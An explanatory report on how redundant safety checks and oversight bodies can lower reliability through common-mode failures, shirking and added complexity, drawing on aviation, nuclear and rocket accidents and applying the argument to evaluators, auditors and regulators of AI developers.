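# How redundant safety organizations can lower reliability through shirking and added complexity

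## What redundancy is and why it should make oversight more reliable

People usually add a second check to a dangerous activity, and often a third after an accident. For example, airlines put two pilots in the cockpit, and governments set up a new agency beside the old one. This is sensible most of the time, but adding checkers can also reduce the amount of checking that gets done. Engineers and social scientists have spent decades working out when this happens.

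NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the psychologist Donald Norman (2004) suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the cause. A reviewer who knows that dozens of colleagues have already looked, and that dozens more will look later, has little reason to look hard. This explanation is a guess that the crash alone cannot confirm. Still, under the ordinary theory of backups, 100 reviewers should almost never miss such an error, so part of the theory must fit these cases badly.

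### Duplication, overlap and layers

Redundancy means having more units able to do a task than the task needs, so that one can fail without the task failing. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how aviation regulators reason about reliability, Downer (2009) points out that engineers associate the word with safety, although in everyday speech it suggests waste. A Boeing 747 has four engines but can fly fairly safely on one. All four run at once, but other spares, such as backup generators, sit idle until they are needed. Idle spares can break without anyone noticing. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator of civil aircraft, criticized the rudder control of the Boeing 737 because its reserve part did so little work that it could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster.

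One form of redundancy is duplication, in which two or more units do the same task by the same method. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance computers on its first flight in June 1996. The software in both generated a number too big for it to handle, and both computers shut down within milliseconds of each other, so the backup could not take over. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

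Overlap means that units have different jobs but can partly do each other's. The political scientist Martin Landau (1969) began *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an emergency landing he had lived through as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned and the plane had no second one, but the pilot was able to land by using parts that had other functions and could do enough of the rudder's work.

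Layers are successive checks, each applied to whatever the previous one let through. NASA layered its Genesis reviews by holding additional reviews after its normal ones.

### The multiplication rule

The case for redundancy rests on one piece of arithmetic. Call the probability that a checker fails to notice a danger that is present its miss rate, and write it *p*. Suppose that *n* checkers work independently and that a warning from any one of them is enough to stop the danger. (Whether one warning should be enough is a separate question, about approval rules.) The danger then gets through only if every checker misses it:

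P(all miss) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

With a miss rate of 10%, one checker lets through 100 of every 1,000 dangers, two let through 10, and three let through 1, or 0.1%. If one checker misses 10% and a much worse one misses 50%, together they miss 5%. Under this rule an extra checker can never do harm, however poor it is, which largely explains why adding one is such a natural response to an accident.

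The rule also lets engineers use redundancy to show that a system is safe, a benefit Downer thinks matters as much as the first. The FAA expects a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, and nobody can run a laboratory test long enough to show that. But if tests show that one unit has a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period, engineers can square the figure and credit a pair of units with 0.00000001, which is ten thousand times lower, without testing the pair. Any mistake in the assumptions behind the multiplication carries over into the figure that the regulator accepts.

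Genesis shows how much the multiplication rule's results can differ from what happens in practice. Even if each of 100 reviewers had a 90% chance of missing the upside-down switches, the chance of all of them missing the fault would be about 1 in 38,000 under the rule. Probably most of the reviewers never looked at the switches, or all relied on the same drawings, or did less than they would have done alone. The rule does not apply in any of these cases.

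### What the rule takes for granted

The rule holds only under four conditions:

1. The checkers are independent: one unit's failure does not change the probability that another fails.
2. Each checker's miss rate stays the same when others join.
3. The extra units bring no new hazards with them.
4. The amount of danger stays the same.

Independence fails most visibly when one outside event hits every unit. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean lost all four engines within minutes because all had taken in ash from the same volcano. They restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. The industry had considered such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to read its signs as an instrument fault.

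Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of dangers, as before, but half of each checker's misses are dangers that none of the three can detect. Those dangers are 5% of the total, so the joint miss rate is about 5% instead of 0.1%, and adding more checkers of the same kind will not bring it below 5%. Layered checks are especially prone to shared misses because a later check receives only the dangers that earlier checks missed, and those tend to be the hard ones.

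Engineers try to restore independence by making the units different. They give the work to separate teams, require different programming languages, or have the units draw on different inputs, as when US Navy navigators compare a satellite position with bearings on landmarks. Experiments that Downer reports found diverse units safer than identical ones, but less safe than truly independent units would be. Designers with the same professional training tend to arrive at similar designs. They also share assumptions about what a normal environment is, so they are all unprepared for the same abnormal one.

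The condition of a fixed miss rate is harmless for engines, but people may slacken when others share their job. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a comment on security at nuclear sites, agreed that it is wrong to assume guards do not affect each other's performance. He added that extra guards can also improve performance, since guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run. According to Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, earlier political science work on duplicated agencies took the agencies' actions as given, which left out their choice of how hard to work.

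Spare units create new hazards because they need managing. An aircraft that can survive the loss of an engine also carries an electronic supervisor that senses the failure, cuts the fuel, adjusts the rudder and compensates for the missing thrust. Any of these functions can fail and cause an accident. Duplicating the supervisor would not solve the problem, because something would then have to manage the two supervisors. However many layers the manufacturer adds, the aircraft still depends on a single device or person working.

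The last condition is easy to overlook because *p*ⁿ gives only the share of dangers that get through, not how many dangers there are. If one checker with a 10% miss rate faces 100 dangers, 10 get past. A second checker should cut that to 1. But if people feel so well protected that they create 1,000 dangers, 10 get past again, and the only effect of the second checker is more activity.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) warned against simply adding guards at nuclear facilities and described ways these conditions fail in practice. A common-mode error is a single fault that disables all the units or the whole system at once. It violates independence, and if the extra unit causes the fault, it also violates the condition about new hazards. Shirking, which is reducing one's own effort because others are expected to do the task, violates the condition of a fixed miss rate.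 Overcompensation, which is taking more risk because protection has been added, violates the condition that the danger stays the same.

### From vacuum tubes to government agencies

The mathematics of redundancy goes back to the early computers, which contained thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Engineers had been trying to improve each component and were running out of ways to do it. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) instead asked whether unreliable components could be arranged into a system more reliable than its parts, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures printed in 1956.

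His simplest answer was to feed the same information into three identical machines and accept the majority result. If each machine errs independently with probability η, the probability that at least two are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is 3η² − 2η³. For η = 10%, this is 2.8%. The three checkers above had a lower failure rate, 0.1%, because a single checker's warning was enough, whereas two wrong machines can outvote a right one.

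The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it does so with probability ε, the error of the whole arrangement is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

and a vote-counter that errs 1% of the time turns the 2.8% into about 3.7%. The vote-counter also limits what repetition can do. Von Neumann showed that if ε is one sixth or more, repeating the procedure pushes the output towards a coin toss, whatever the quality of the machines. Below that threshold the error settles at a level slightly above ε. A group of checkers can face the same limit when a single office has to combine their findings.

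Achieving this kind of reliability by tripling the parts at every step of a 160-step calculation would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which von Neumann estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. He proposed instead carrying each signal on a bundle of lines and taking the value that a large majority of the lines carried. This needed around 20,000 lines per bundle, and he called it impractical with the technology of the day.

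He was also frank about what the results depended on, so doubts about the first two conditions date back to the original theory. He made independence an explicit condition in the lectures. Without it, the only general guarantee is that the error stays below ε + 3η, which is worse than the η of a single machine. In the bundled design, he had to shuffle the lines between stages so that errors would not coincide. He also assumed that a component fails at a constant rate, whatever its inputs and history. "This is an unrealistic assumption," he wrote, but he did not take up the harder problem.

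Landau took the idea into public administration, where the usual view was that two agencies should not do the same job. He called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system," credited its reliability to that redundancy, and thought government should learn from it. If one agency fails, he argued, another can still do the work. He also thought redundancy helped organizations find mistakes. In passages reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, a blog post on American defense procurement, he wrote that an organization stripped to the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors because it would have nothing to compare its results with. He saw any plan put into effect as an experiment that needs controls, so he wanted agencies to try several competing strategies separately and at the same time. The blog post's own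 example is the F-35 fighter, a single program with no rival for the Pentagon to compare it with.

The argument about comparison does not need the multiplication rule and can hold even if the units are not fully independent, but the units must differ. Ariane's two computers agreed perfectly, so comparing them would have revealed nothing.

Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of urban transit, was the first book-length test of Landau's idea on public agencies. Bendor also helped turn the idea into formal theory. According to Ting's *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (2002), the insight of this literature is that politicians can insure themselves against "random failures in individual agencies". Redundancy may not protect them when an agency fails because it has decided to leave the work to another agency, since that failure is not random.

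### The bodies that check AI developers

Several outside bodies now check the companies that build advanced AI systems. In this report, an overseer is any body that checks an AI developer, and there are three kinds.

An evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government but works with developers by agreement and has no legal power to compel them.

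An auditor checks whether a developer has done what its own policy or the law requires. The American firm Schellman did a limited version of this in January 2025, when it certified Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, against ISO 42001. ISO 42001 is a voluntary international standard under which a company sets policies for managing its AI systems and shows that it follows them.

A regulator is a public authority that can demand information, impose duties or issue penalties. The European Commission's AI Office has this role for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

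All the forms of redundancy can occur among such bodies. Two evaluators that run similar tests on the same model are duplicates. A regulator and an auditor that both examine a developer's safety procedures overlap. Oversight is layered when a model passes the developer's own tests, then an evaluator's, and then comes under a regulator's supervision.

The multiplication rule is harder to apply to AI oversight than to aviation, even if its four conditions hold. An engine maker can run engines until they fail and count the failures. Measuring an overseer's miss rate requires counting the dangers it did not notice, and these come to light only when something goes wrong, unless someone plants a known fault or another body finds the real one. For now, any value of *p* for an AI overseer is mostly a guess.

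## Why added safety layers can cause accidents

The multiplication rule assumes that an extra unit adds no new hazards. This is usually close enough to true for simple equipment. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the assumption fails in systems like nuclear power plants, where a safety device is one more part that can break and can affect the parts around it. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

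### Perrow's theory

In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow writes that it took four failures to cause the Three Mile Island accident. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one failure alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours in and seen the problem.

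He traced such accidents to two properties of a system. The first, interactive complexity, means that the parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, a fault near the end of the process can show up near the beginning. An assembly line has mostly linear interactions, meaning each step affects the next one and little else.

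Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. The steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. Backups must be built into the design because people will not have time to improvise them. A university is loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or postpone a decision.

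The two properties vary separately, and Perrow sorted systems by both:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

His argument that some accidents are unavoidable starts from the claim that nothing people build is perfect. Equipment, procedures and operators all sometimes fail, so designers add safeguards against the failures they can foresee. In a complex system, two small failures will occasionally combine in a way nobody foresaw. The safeguards may then not work, and the operators will not understand what they are seeing. They have time to work it out if the system is loosely coupled, but in a tightly coupled system the damage spreads before they can. A dam is dangerous too, but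 the cause of its failure is easy to understand, even if nobody can stop the water.

Perrow called these "normal" accidents, or system accidents. He used "normal" to mean that they are an inescapable result of how the system is built, though he expected them to be rare.

A safety device helps against the failures its designers had in mind, but it also adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. A system of 100 parts contains 4,950 possible pairs, and adding one part creates 100 more. In a modern airliner, which has over a million parts, adding one creates over a million more pairs. In a linear system, almost none of these pairs interact. In a complex system, the designers cannot be sure which ones do, and they would also have to consider combinations of three or more parts. Several researchers whom Downer cites think redundancy can add so much complexity that it becomes the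 main source of unreliability. Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups made it unpredictable even to its designers.

The theory covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. Perrow did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Challenger explosion or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. He thought most accidents were preventable in this way. He also thought that redesigning systems could make them safer, as it did when air traffic control adopted separation rules and narrow routes that left more room between aircraft. He wanted society to redesign, scale back or abandon the systems that combine both properties and could kill hundreds of people at once.

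### The Fermi reactor

The Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan partially melted down in 1966 because of a part its designers had added to make a meltdown less dangerous. Liquid sodium cooled the reactor, entering at the bottom of the vessel and flowing up through the fuel. Late in the design, as the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, someone worried that molten fuel from a damaged core would collect in one place and restart the chain reaction. The designers therefore put cone-shaped metal guides at the bottom of the vessel to spread the fuel out, and covered the guides with six thin liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

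Two of the liners came loose, and the sodium carried them upward until they obstructed the flow into the core. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes later calculations and experiments that indicated two fuel assemblies had lost about 97% of their coolant.

In June 1966 the sodium leaving some of the fuel was 20 to 25% hotter than it should have been, and by August it was 40 to 47% hotter. Workers suspected faulty thermometers. They moved four fuel assemblies to new positions to find out whether the fuel or the instruments were causing the high readings, and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next day, at about 15% power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of another had melted.

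People often get the details of this accident wrong. Early press reports blamed a beer can that builders had supposedly left inside. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the accident permanently disabled the reactor, but according to Michigan News Source it restarted after nearly four years and ran until 1972. Lochbaum (2013) gives the power level as 50%, apparently confusing the accident with the August test. Nobody was hurt, and no elevated radiation escaped.

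The liners were installed in case of a complete loss of coolant, but engineers later decided that this could not happen and that the guides served no useful safety purpose. The liners therefore had no benefit to justify even a small risk of their coming loose.

But Fermi fits only part of Perrow's theory. The problem developed over about four months, so the operators had time to respond, which they would not have had in a tightly coupled system. They had accurate readings but did not believe them. Lochbaum also thinks the designers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke off. The case is good evidence that safety equipment can create a new hazard, but weak evidence that such accidents are unavoidable.

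### Deciding which unit has failed

Spare units need a supervisor, and adding a second supervisor only creates a need for a third to manage them both. Part of the supervisor's job is to tell which unit has failed. This can be hard when two units disagree, because the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong.

Whatever makes this decision has to be at least as reliable as the most critical equipment it manages. A 1993 report to the FAA, which Downer quotes, said that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Designers hope to make them simpler than the equipment they manage, but the mechanisms tend to become complicated too. Designers can instead leave the decision to a person, such as a pilot, but pilots make mistakes and depend on gauges and sensors that can fail.

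Downer's example is the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 near Kegworth, England, on 8 January 1989, after the crew shut down the wrong one of its two engines. He writes that one engine probably caught fire and that a miswired warning system led the pilot to shut down the other. He puts the death toll at 44.

The official investigation contradicts much of this. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) puts the number of deaths at 47. The investigators found no sign of crossed wires, and tests indicated that the engine instruments had been working. The fire detector had a hidden fault that could have kept it silent, but it did give a warning 36 seconds before impact. Wiring was suspected early on, and the authorities ordered extra checks on similar aircraft. Within a few months the investigators seemed to have discounted wiring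 as a cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine in British Crash, Probers Find*.

A fan blade broke in the left engine as the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet. The crew felt heavy shaking and smelled burning, but no alarm sounded. When the commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." The commander also suspected the right engine, because he thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin and believed the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air. According to the FAA's *British Midland Flight 92, G-OBME*, this reasoning would have been sound on some older aircraft he had flown.

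The crew began to reduce the right engine's power 19 seconds after the shaking started, and the shaking stopped. It stopped because they had switched off the automatic throttle to reduce the power, which allowed the damaged left engine to settle down. With the right engine idling, they could no longer compare the two engines' readings to check their diagnosis. They shut the right engine down about two minutes after the blade broke. The left engine kept running until the final approach and lost power 53 seconds before the crash.

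Downer adds that the pilot disregarded the vibration gauges because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable. But Trimble found that neither pilot had noticed the reading, although the left gauge stayed at its maximum for about three minutes. The gauge's pointer was small and easy to miss, and no alarm drew attention to it.

Downer is wrong about the wiring, but the crash still supports his general point. The aircraft could fly on one engine and still had a working one, so its safety depended on the crew correctly identifying the damaged engine. The same kind of blade failure later happened on two other 737-400s, and neither crashed. Extra observers did not help at Kegworth either. Three cabin attendants and many passengers saw flames or sparks from the left engine, but nobody corrected the commander when he told the passengers that the trouble was in the right one. Trimble suggests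 that people assumed the pilots already knew whatever could be seen from the cabin.

American and French regulators had jointly certified the engine, and the British regulator accepted their certificate under an agreement with the Americans. All three relied on the manufacturer's sea-level tests, which did not reveal a dangerous vibration that appeared at high power above 10,000 feet. Three regulators therefore gave no more protection against this fault than one would have.

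### Sagan and nuclear near misses

Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the American nuclear forces of the Cold War in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces were a hard test for the theory because they had strict discipline, plenty of money and many backups, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan examined their accidents and near misses and found several in which a safeguard had created the danger.

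One such accident was the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, on 21 January 1968. The United States had a radar station at Thule to detect Soviet missiles. If contact with the station broke off, commanders would need to know whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or communications had failed. The Air Force therefore kept a bomber flying nearby to check, and the bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. A fire on board forced the crew to bail out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with the radar station and the bomber at the same time, just as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

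The other case is a false warning on 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. The military had pointed some of its space-tracking radars at Cuba to cover a gap in its warning system. That morning, operators at the radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack was running just as a real satellite came into view, and the operators mistook the combination for a launch. The alarm ended when the predicted explosion did not happen. A test of the warning system had helped cause a false warning, much as some AI safety tests caused real security breaches in 2026.

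In Downer's summary, Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backups in the missile-warning system had "nearly triggered nuclear wars". How close they came is a matter of judgment, since in the 1962 case people waited for more evidence and did not retaliate.

According to Perrow, Sagan also added to the theory by giving more weight to the limits on what people in an organization can foresee and to the interests of the groups inside it. These interests made training less effective and often kept the military from learning from its accidents. But Sagan did not think the organizations were incompetent. He wrote that the military had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", in a passage the blogger Milan reprinted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Political leaders had asked for weapons that would always work when ordered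 and never go off otherwise, and he thought no organization could guarantee both.

### Organizations that rarely fail

A group of researchers centered on the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organizations do very dangerous work with few accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations and studied them by watching people at work. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). La Porte and Paula Consolini drew on the carriers and air traffic control in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991).

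Rochlin and his colleagues saw a great deal of overlap on the aircraft carriers. Many people followed the same landing over several communication channels and talked constantly, so they could catch each other's mistakes. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations if they saw something dangerous. In air traffic control, colleagues gathered around a busy controller's screen to help watch for trouble. The researchers credited this redundancy with much of the safety they saw. According to Downer, they scorned management models that would remove it to save money.

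This redundancy differs from a spare engine because the people on deck are not independent of one another. Their contact makes the extra checking useful. At Kegworth, by contrast, the people in the cabin had the right information but did not pass it on. The researchers also credited other factors, including technical expertise, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the good record was due to redundancy.

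These organizations also may not contradict Perrow. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) argues that air traffic control is safe largely because it is loosely coupled. Controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technology. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues infer from this that the organizations were not interactively complex, in which case Perrow would not have predicted frequent system accidents there.

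They also object to how the school chose its cases. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. In a dangerous activity, one can imagine a failure every second, so almost any organization that is still operating would pass. They would rather compare accident rates per unit of activity, and they say carrier landings have a relatively high rate.

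### What evidence could settle the disagreement

Perrow's classification has problems. Leveson and colleagues point out that airliners and nuclear weapons are in his most dangerous category, although airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mining is lower on his chart but has a long history of deadly accidents. Perrow could answer that most mining accidents are ordinary component failures, which his theory does not cover. A harder objection to answer is one he raised himself, that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled systems were partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, their accident records cannot support the theory.

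In a fair test, researchers would rate the complexity and coupling of particular designs without knowing their accident records, then compare accident rates among systems with similar hazards. The sample would have to include systems without accidents. Perrow complained that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident rarely look for other plants with the same conditions and no accident. To judge redundancy in particular, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without the extra unit, and count the failures it caused as well as those it prevented.

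There are too few of the worst disasters to do this, so both schools study near misses. Leveson and colleagues note that Sagan's cases can be read as evidence either that the United States was lucky or that its defenses worked well.

A record of near misses without a disaster does little to settle whether the high-reliability school or Perrow and Sagan are right. Suppose a system has had 20 near misses and no disaster, and each near miss had the same independent chance of becoming one. If that chance was 1%, the probability of getting through all 20 safely was about 82%. If it was 5%, the probability was about 36%. A clean record would not be very surprising in either case, although the second system is five times as dangerous. Even a 14% chance per near miss would leave about a 5% probability of a clean record. Knowing how each near miss ended would help more. A near miss stopped by a backup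 that would reliably work again supports the high-reliability school, while one that ended well because an aircraft happened to come down on the ice and not on the base supports Perrow and Sagan.

The disagreement also leaves out safety measures other than redundancy. Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's point that redundancy adds complexity and can encourage people to take risks, but they deny that safety has to depend on redundancy, which they consider one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a safer one or simplify the design.

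### More guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people feared that terrorists would strike American nuclear facilities next, and experts urged Congress to add guards and patrols. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* responded to these calls with a warning, though Sagan understood why the idea was tempting. After a disaster, leaders have to show that they are doing something, and hiring guards is simple and visible even when nobody is sure what went wrong.

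The article extended Perrow's theory from technology to the people who protect it. Sagan named three ways adding people could backfire: catastrophic common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation. Bunn thought the issue arises well beyond nuclear sites, in nearly any system where someone must decide how many people to assign to a task critical to safety or security.

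## How an extra unit can add a way for everything to fail

People use the term common-mode error for two different problems. One is a shared cause that disables every unit at once, such as a cloud of ash that stops all of an aircraft's engines. An extra unit doesn't help against this. The other is a unit that can destroy the whole system, such as an engine that explodes and brings the aircraft down. Each extra unit of this kind adds another small chance of losing everything.

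The Farnam Street blog post *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's definition, which covers both problems, although his argument was mostly about destructive units. Norman's summary of the definition in *With safety and security, more can be less* describes only shared causes.

### One cause that defeats every unit

The British Airways 747 that flew into volcanic ash in 1982 had four working engines, and all four stopped. A fifth would have taken in the same ash and stopped too. Nineteen days later, a Singapore Airlines 747 had to shut down three engines in ash from the same volcano, and in December 1989 a KLM 747 lost all four over Alaska. All three aircraft landed safely. After the Singapore Airlines incident, the Indonesian authorities closed the airspace and moved the air routes to keep aircraft away from the ash.

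Maintenance staff can also be a shared cause of failure. Downer mentions a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed because the same crew had serviced all three and left the seals out of the oil lines each time.

The shared cause on Ariane 5 was software. The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems to measure its orientation and movement, one active and the other running alongside as a standby. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official report by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, traced the accident to a routine kept from the older Ariane 4. The routine aligned the system before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, so the routine produced a number above 32,767, the largest its 16-bit format could hold. The standby's computer shut down first, and the active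 system's computer followed within a fraction of a second. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

This small error was fatal partly because there was a backup. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error. According to the Board, people in the Ariane program were used to planning only for random hardware faults. Shutting down a unit with such a fault makes sense when a working spare can take over. Here neither unit was broken, and the Board thought both could have kept supplying their best estimates.

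Several layers of testing had also missed the fault. Nobody had run the units through Ariane 5's actual flight path, and simulations of complete flights had used software in their place. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, promised that the units would no longer shut down on detecting a fault, and that there would be "overlaps and deliberate redundancy between successive tests". The agency still wanted redundancy, in the form of tests that would catch what the others missed.

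### How many engines are safest

In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but fragments had cut all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer the plane. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the remaining engines, and some passengers survived the crash landing.

Norman calls this kind of accident a classic case of a shared cause, which is correct for the hydraulics. For the engines, it is a case of a destructive unit, since one engine did damage that the other two could not make up for. An engineer choosing the number of hydraulic systems would therefore draw a different lesson from it than one choosing the number of engines.

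Downer shows how this affects the choice of engines by imagining a very unreliable aircraft. During a flight, each engine has a 90% chance of working, a 9% chance of stopping without exploding and a 1% chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. The engines fail independently, and the aircraft can fly on one.

An aircraft with *n* engines avoids an explosion with probability 0.99ⁿ. This includes the case in which every engine stops quietly, which has probability 0.09ⁿ and also ends in disaster, so it has to be subtracted:

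P(disaster) = 1 − (0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ)

Downer gives the assumptions and the conclusion in words. The percentages work out as follows, with the ordinary multiplication rule for comparison:

| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop quietly | Total chance of disaster | Multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.81% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
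| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% | 0.01% |

Two engines are the safest choice. The second engine cuts the chance of losing all power by about 8.2 percentage points and raises the chance of an explosion by about 1 point. The third adds about as much explosion risk but cuts the chance of losing all power by only 0.7 points, because little of that risk remains. Each further engine cuts it by about one eleventh as much as the one before, while adding nearly the same explosion risk. So there is a best number of units whenever each one has some fixed chance of destroying the system.

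An aircraft with more than the best number of engines can still be safer than one with no spare. Downer's aircraft would need eleven engines before it became more dangerous than with one. These numbers depend heavily on the share of engine failures that are explosions. If one failure in 20 were an explosion, three engines would be safest, with a 1.6% chance of disaster. Sagan's illustration assumed that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. At that rate, Downer's aircraft would have an 11.5% chance of disaster with three engines, which is worse than with one.

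Spare engines are also less useful when each engine is more reliable. Suppose engines failed once in 1,000 flights, and one failure in ten was still an explosion. Two engines would almost never both stop without exploding on the same flight, so a third would add over 100 times as much risk as it removed.

According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind to conclude that its 777 would have a lower risk of serious accidents with two engines than with three or more. Downer repeats the claim but takes it from Sagan, so it is not independent evidence. Boeing also had a financial reason to favor this conclusion, since two engines are cheaper than four. Sagan added that in more complex systems it is hard to know when to stop adding safety devices, because nobody can predict the probabilities of very rare events well.

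### Guards who work for the attacker

Sagan applied the same argument to guards at nuclear sites. A guard can be an insider, someone who uses their access to the site to help an attacker. *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of guard forces, compares the insider to the engine that catches fire. Hiring more guards makes it less likely that too few will be able to fight, but more likely that at least one is an insider.

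If each guard independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an insider, a force of 100 has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 200 has about an 18% chance. Rapid hiring could raise the risk further. Ghaffarzadegan assumes that infiltration becomes easier as a force outgrows its managers' ability to supervise it. If doubling the force also doubled each guard's chance of being an insider, the expected number of insiders would quadruple.

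Bunn agreed that hurried recruitment can weaken background checks. He cited evidence, including interviews with guards, that suggested this was happening at some American nuclear power plants after regulators ordered tighter security in response to the September 11 attacks. Even good checks do not remove the risk, and Sagan told Stanford News that it was a common mistake to think they did (*Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*).

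But Bunn also argued that a larger force can cope better with an insider. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four. With 20 guards it becomes 19 against four, and the insider makes little difference. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody can do a critical task alone. Guards of American nuclear weapons use such a rule, and their Russian counterparts use a three-person rule.

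Bunn's first argument works only when the insider has to help win a fight. It does not apply when an insider can open a door, disable an alarm or pass on a secret alone, because the loyal guards may not notice until it is too late. In those cases the two-person rule is the better protection. Suppose the 100 guards work in 50 fixed pairs and an insider can do damage only if their partner is also an insider. The chance that at least one of the pairs consists of two insiders is about 1 in 20,000, compared with a chance of about 1 in 10 that the force contains at least one insider.

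That figure depends on the two partners being independent, but both can turn against an employer for the same reason. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a later work by Bunn and Sagan, discusses the bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. She ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in June 1984, and Sikh guards remained in her security unit. Two of them killed her that October, and a rule requiring two guards to be present would not have stopped them.

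### Giving overseers access to AI models

The argument probably also applies to organizations that check AI developers, although this is an inference from examples involving aircraft and guards. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates for any real organization.

An evaluator's access to a model can range from sending it questions through the developer's systems to holding a copy of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. Evaluators may also hold hazardous test material, such as questions and answers about making biological weapons. Auditors and regulators have less need for weights, but they may collect descriptions of a developer's security that would help a thief.

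Each body that holds such material is another place it can leak from, through a break-in, a mistake or an insider. As with an engine explosion, one leak is enough to cause the harm, and the other overseers cannot undo it. If five overseers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, on top of the risk that the developer leaks them.

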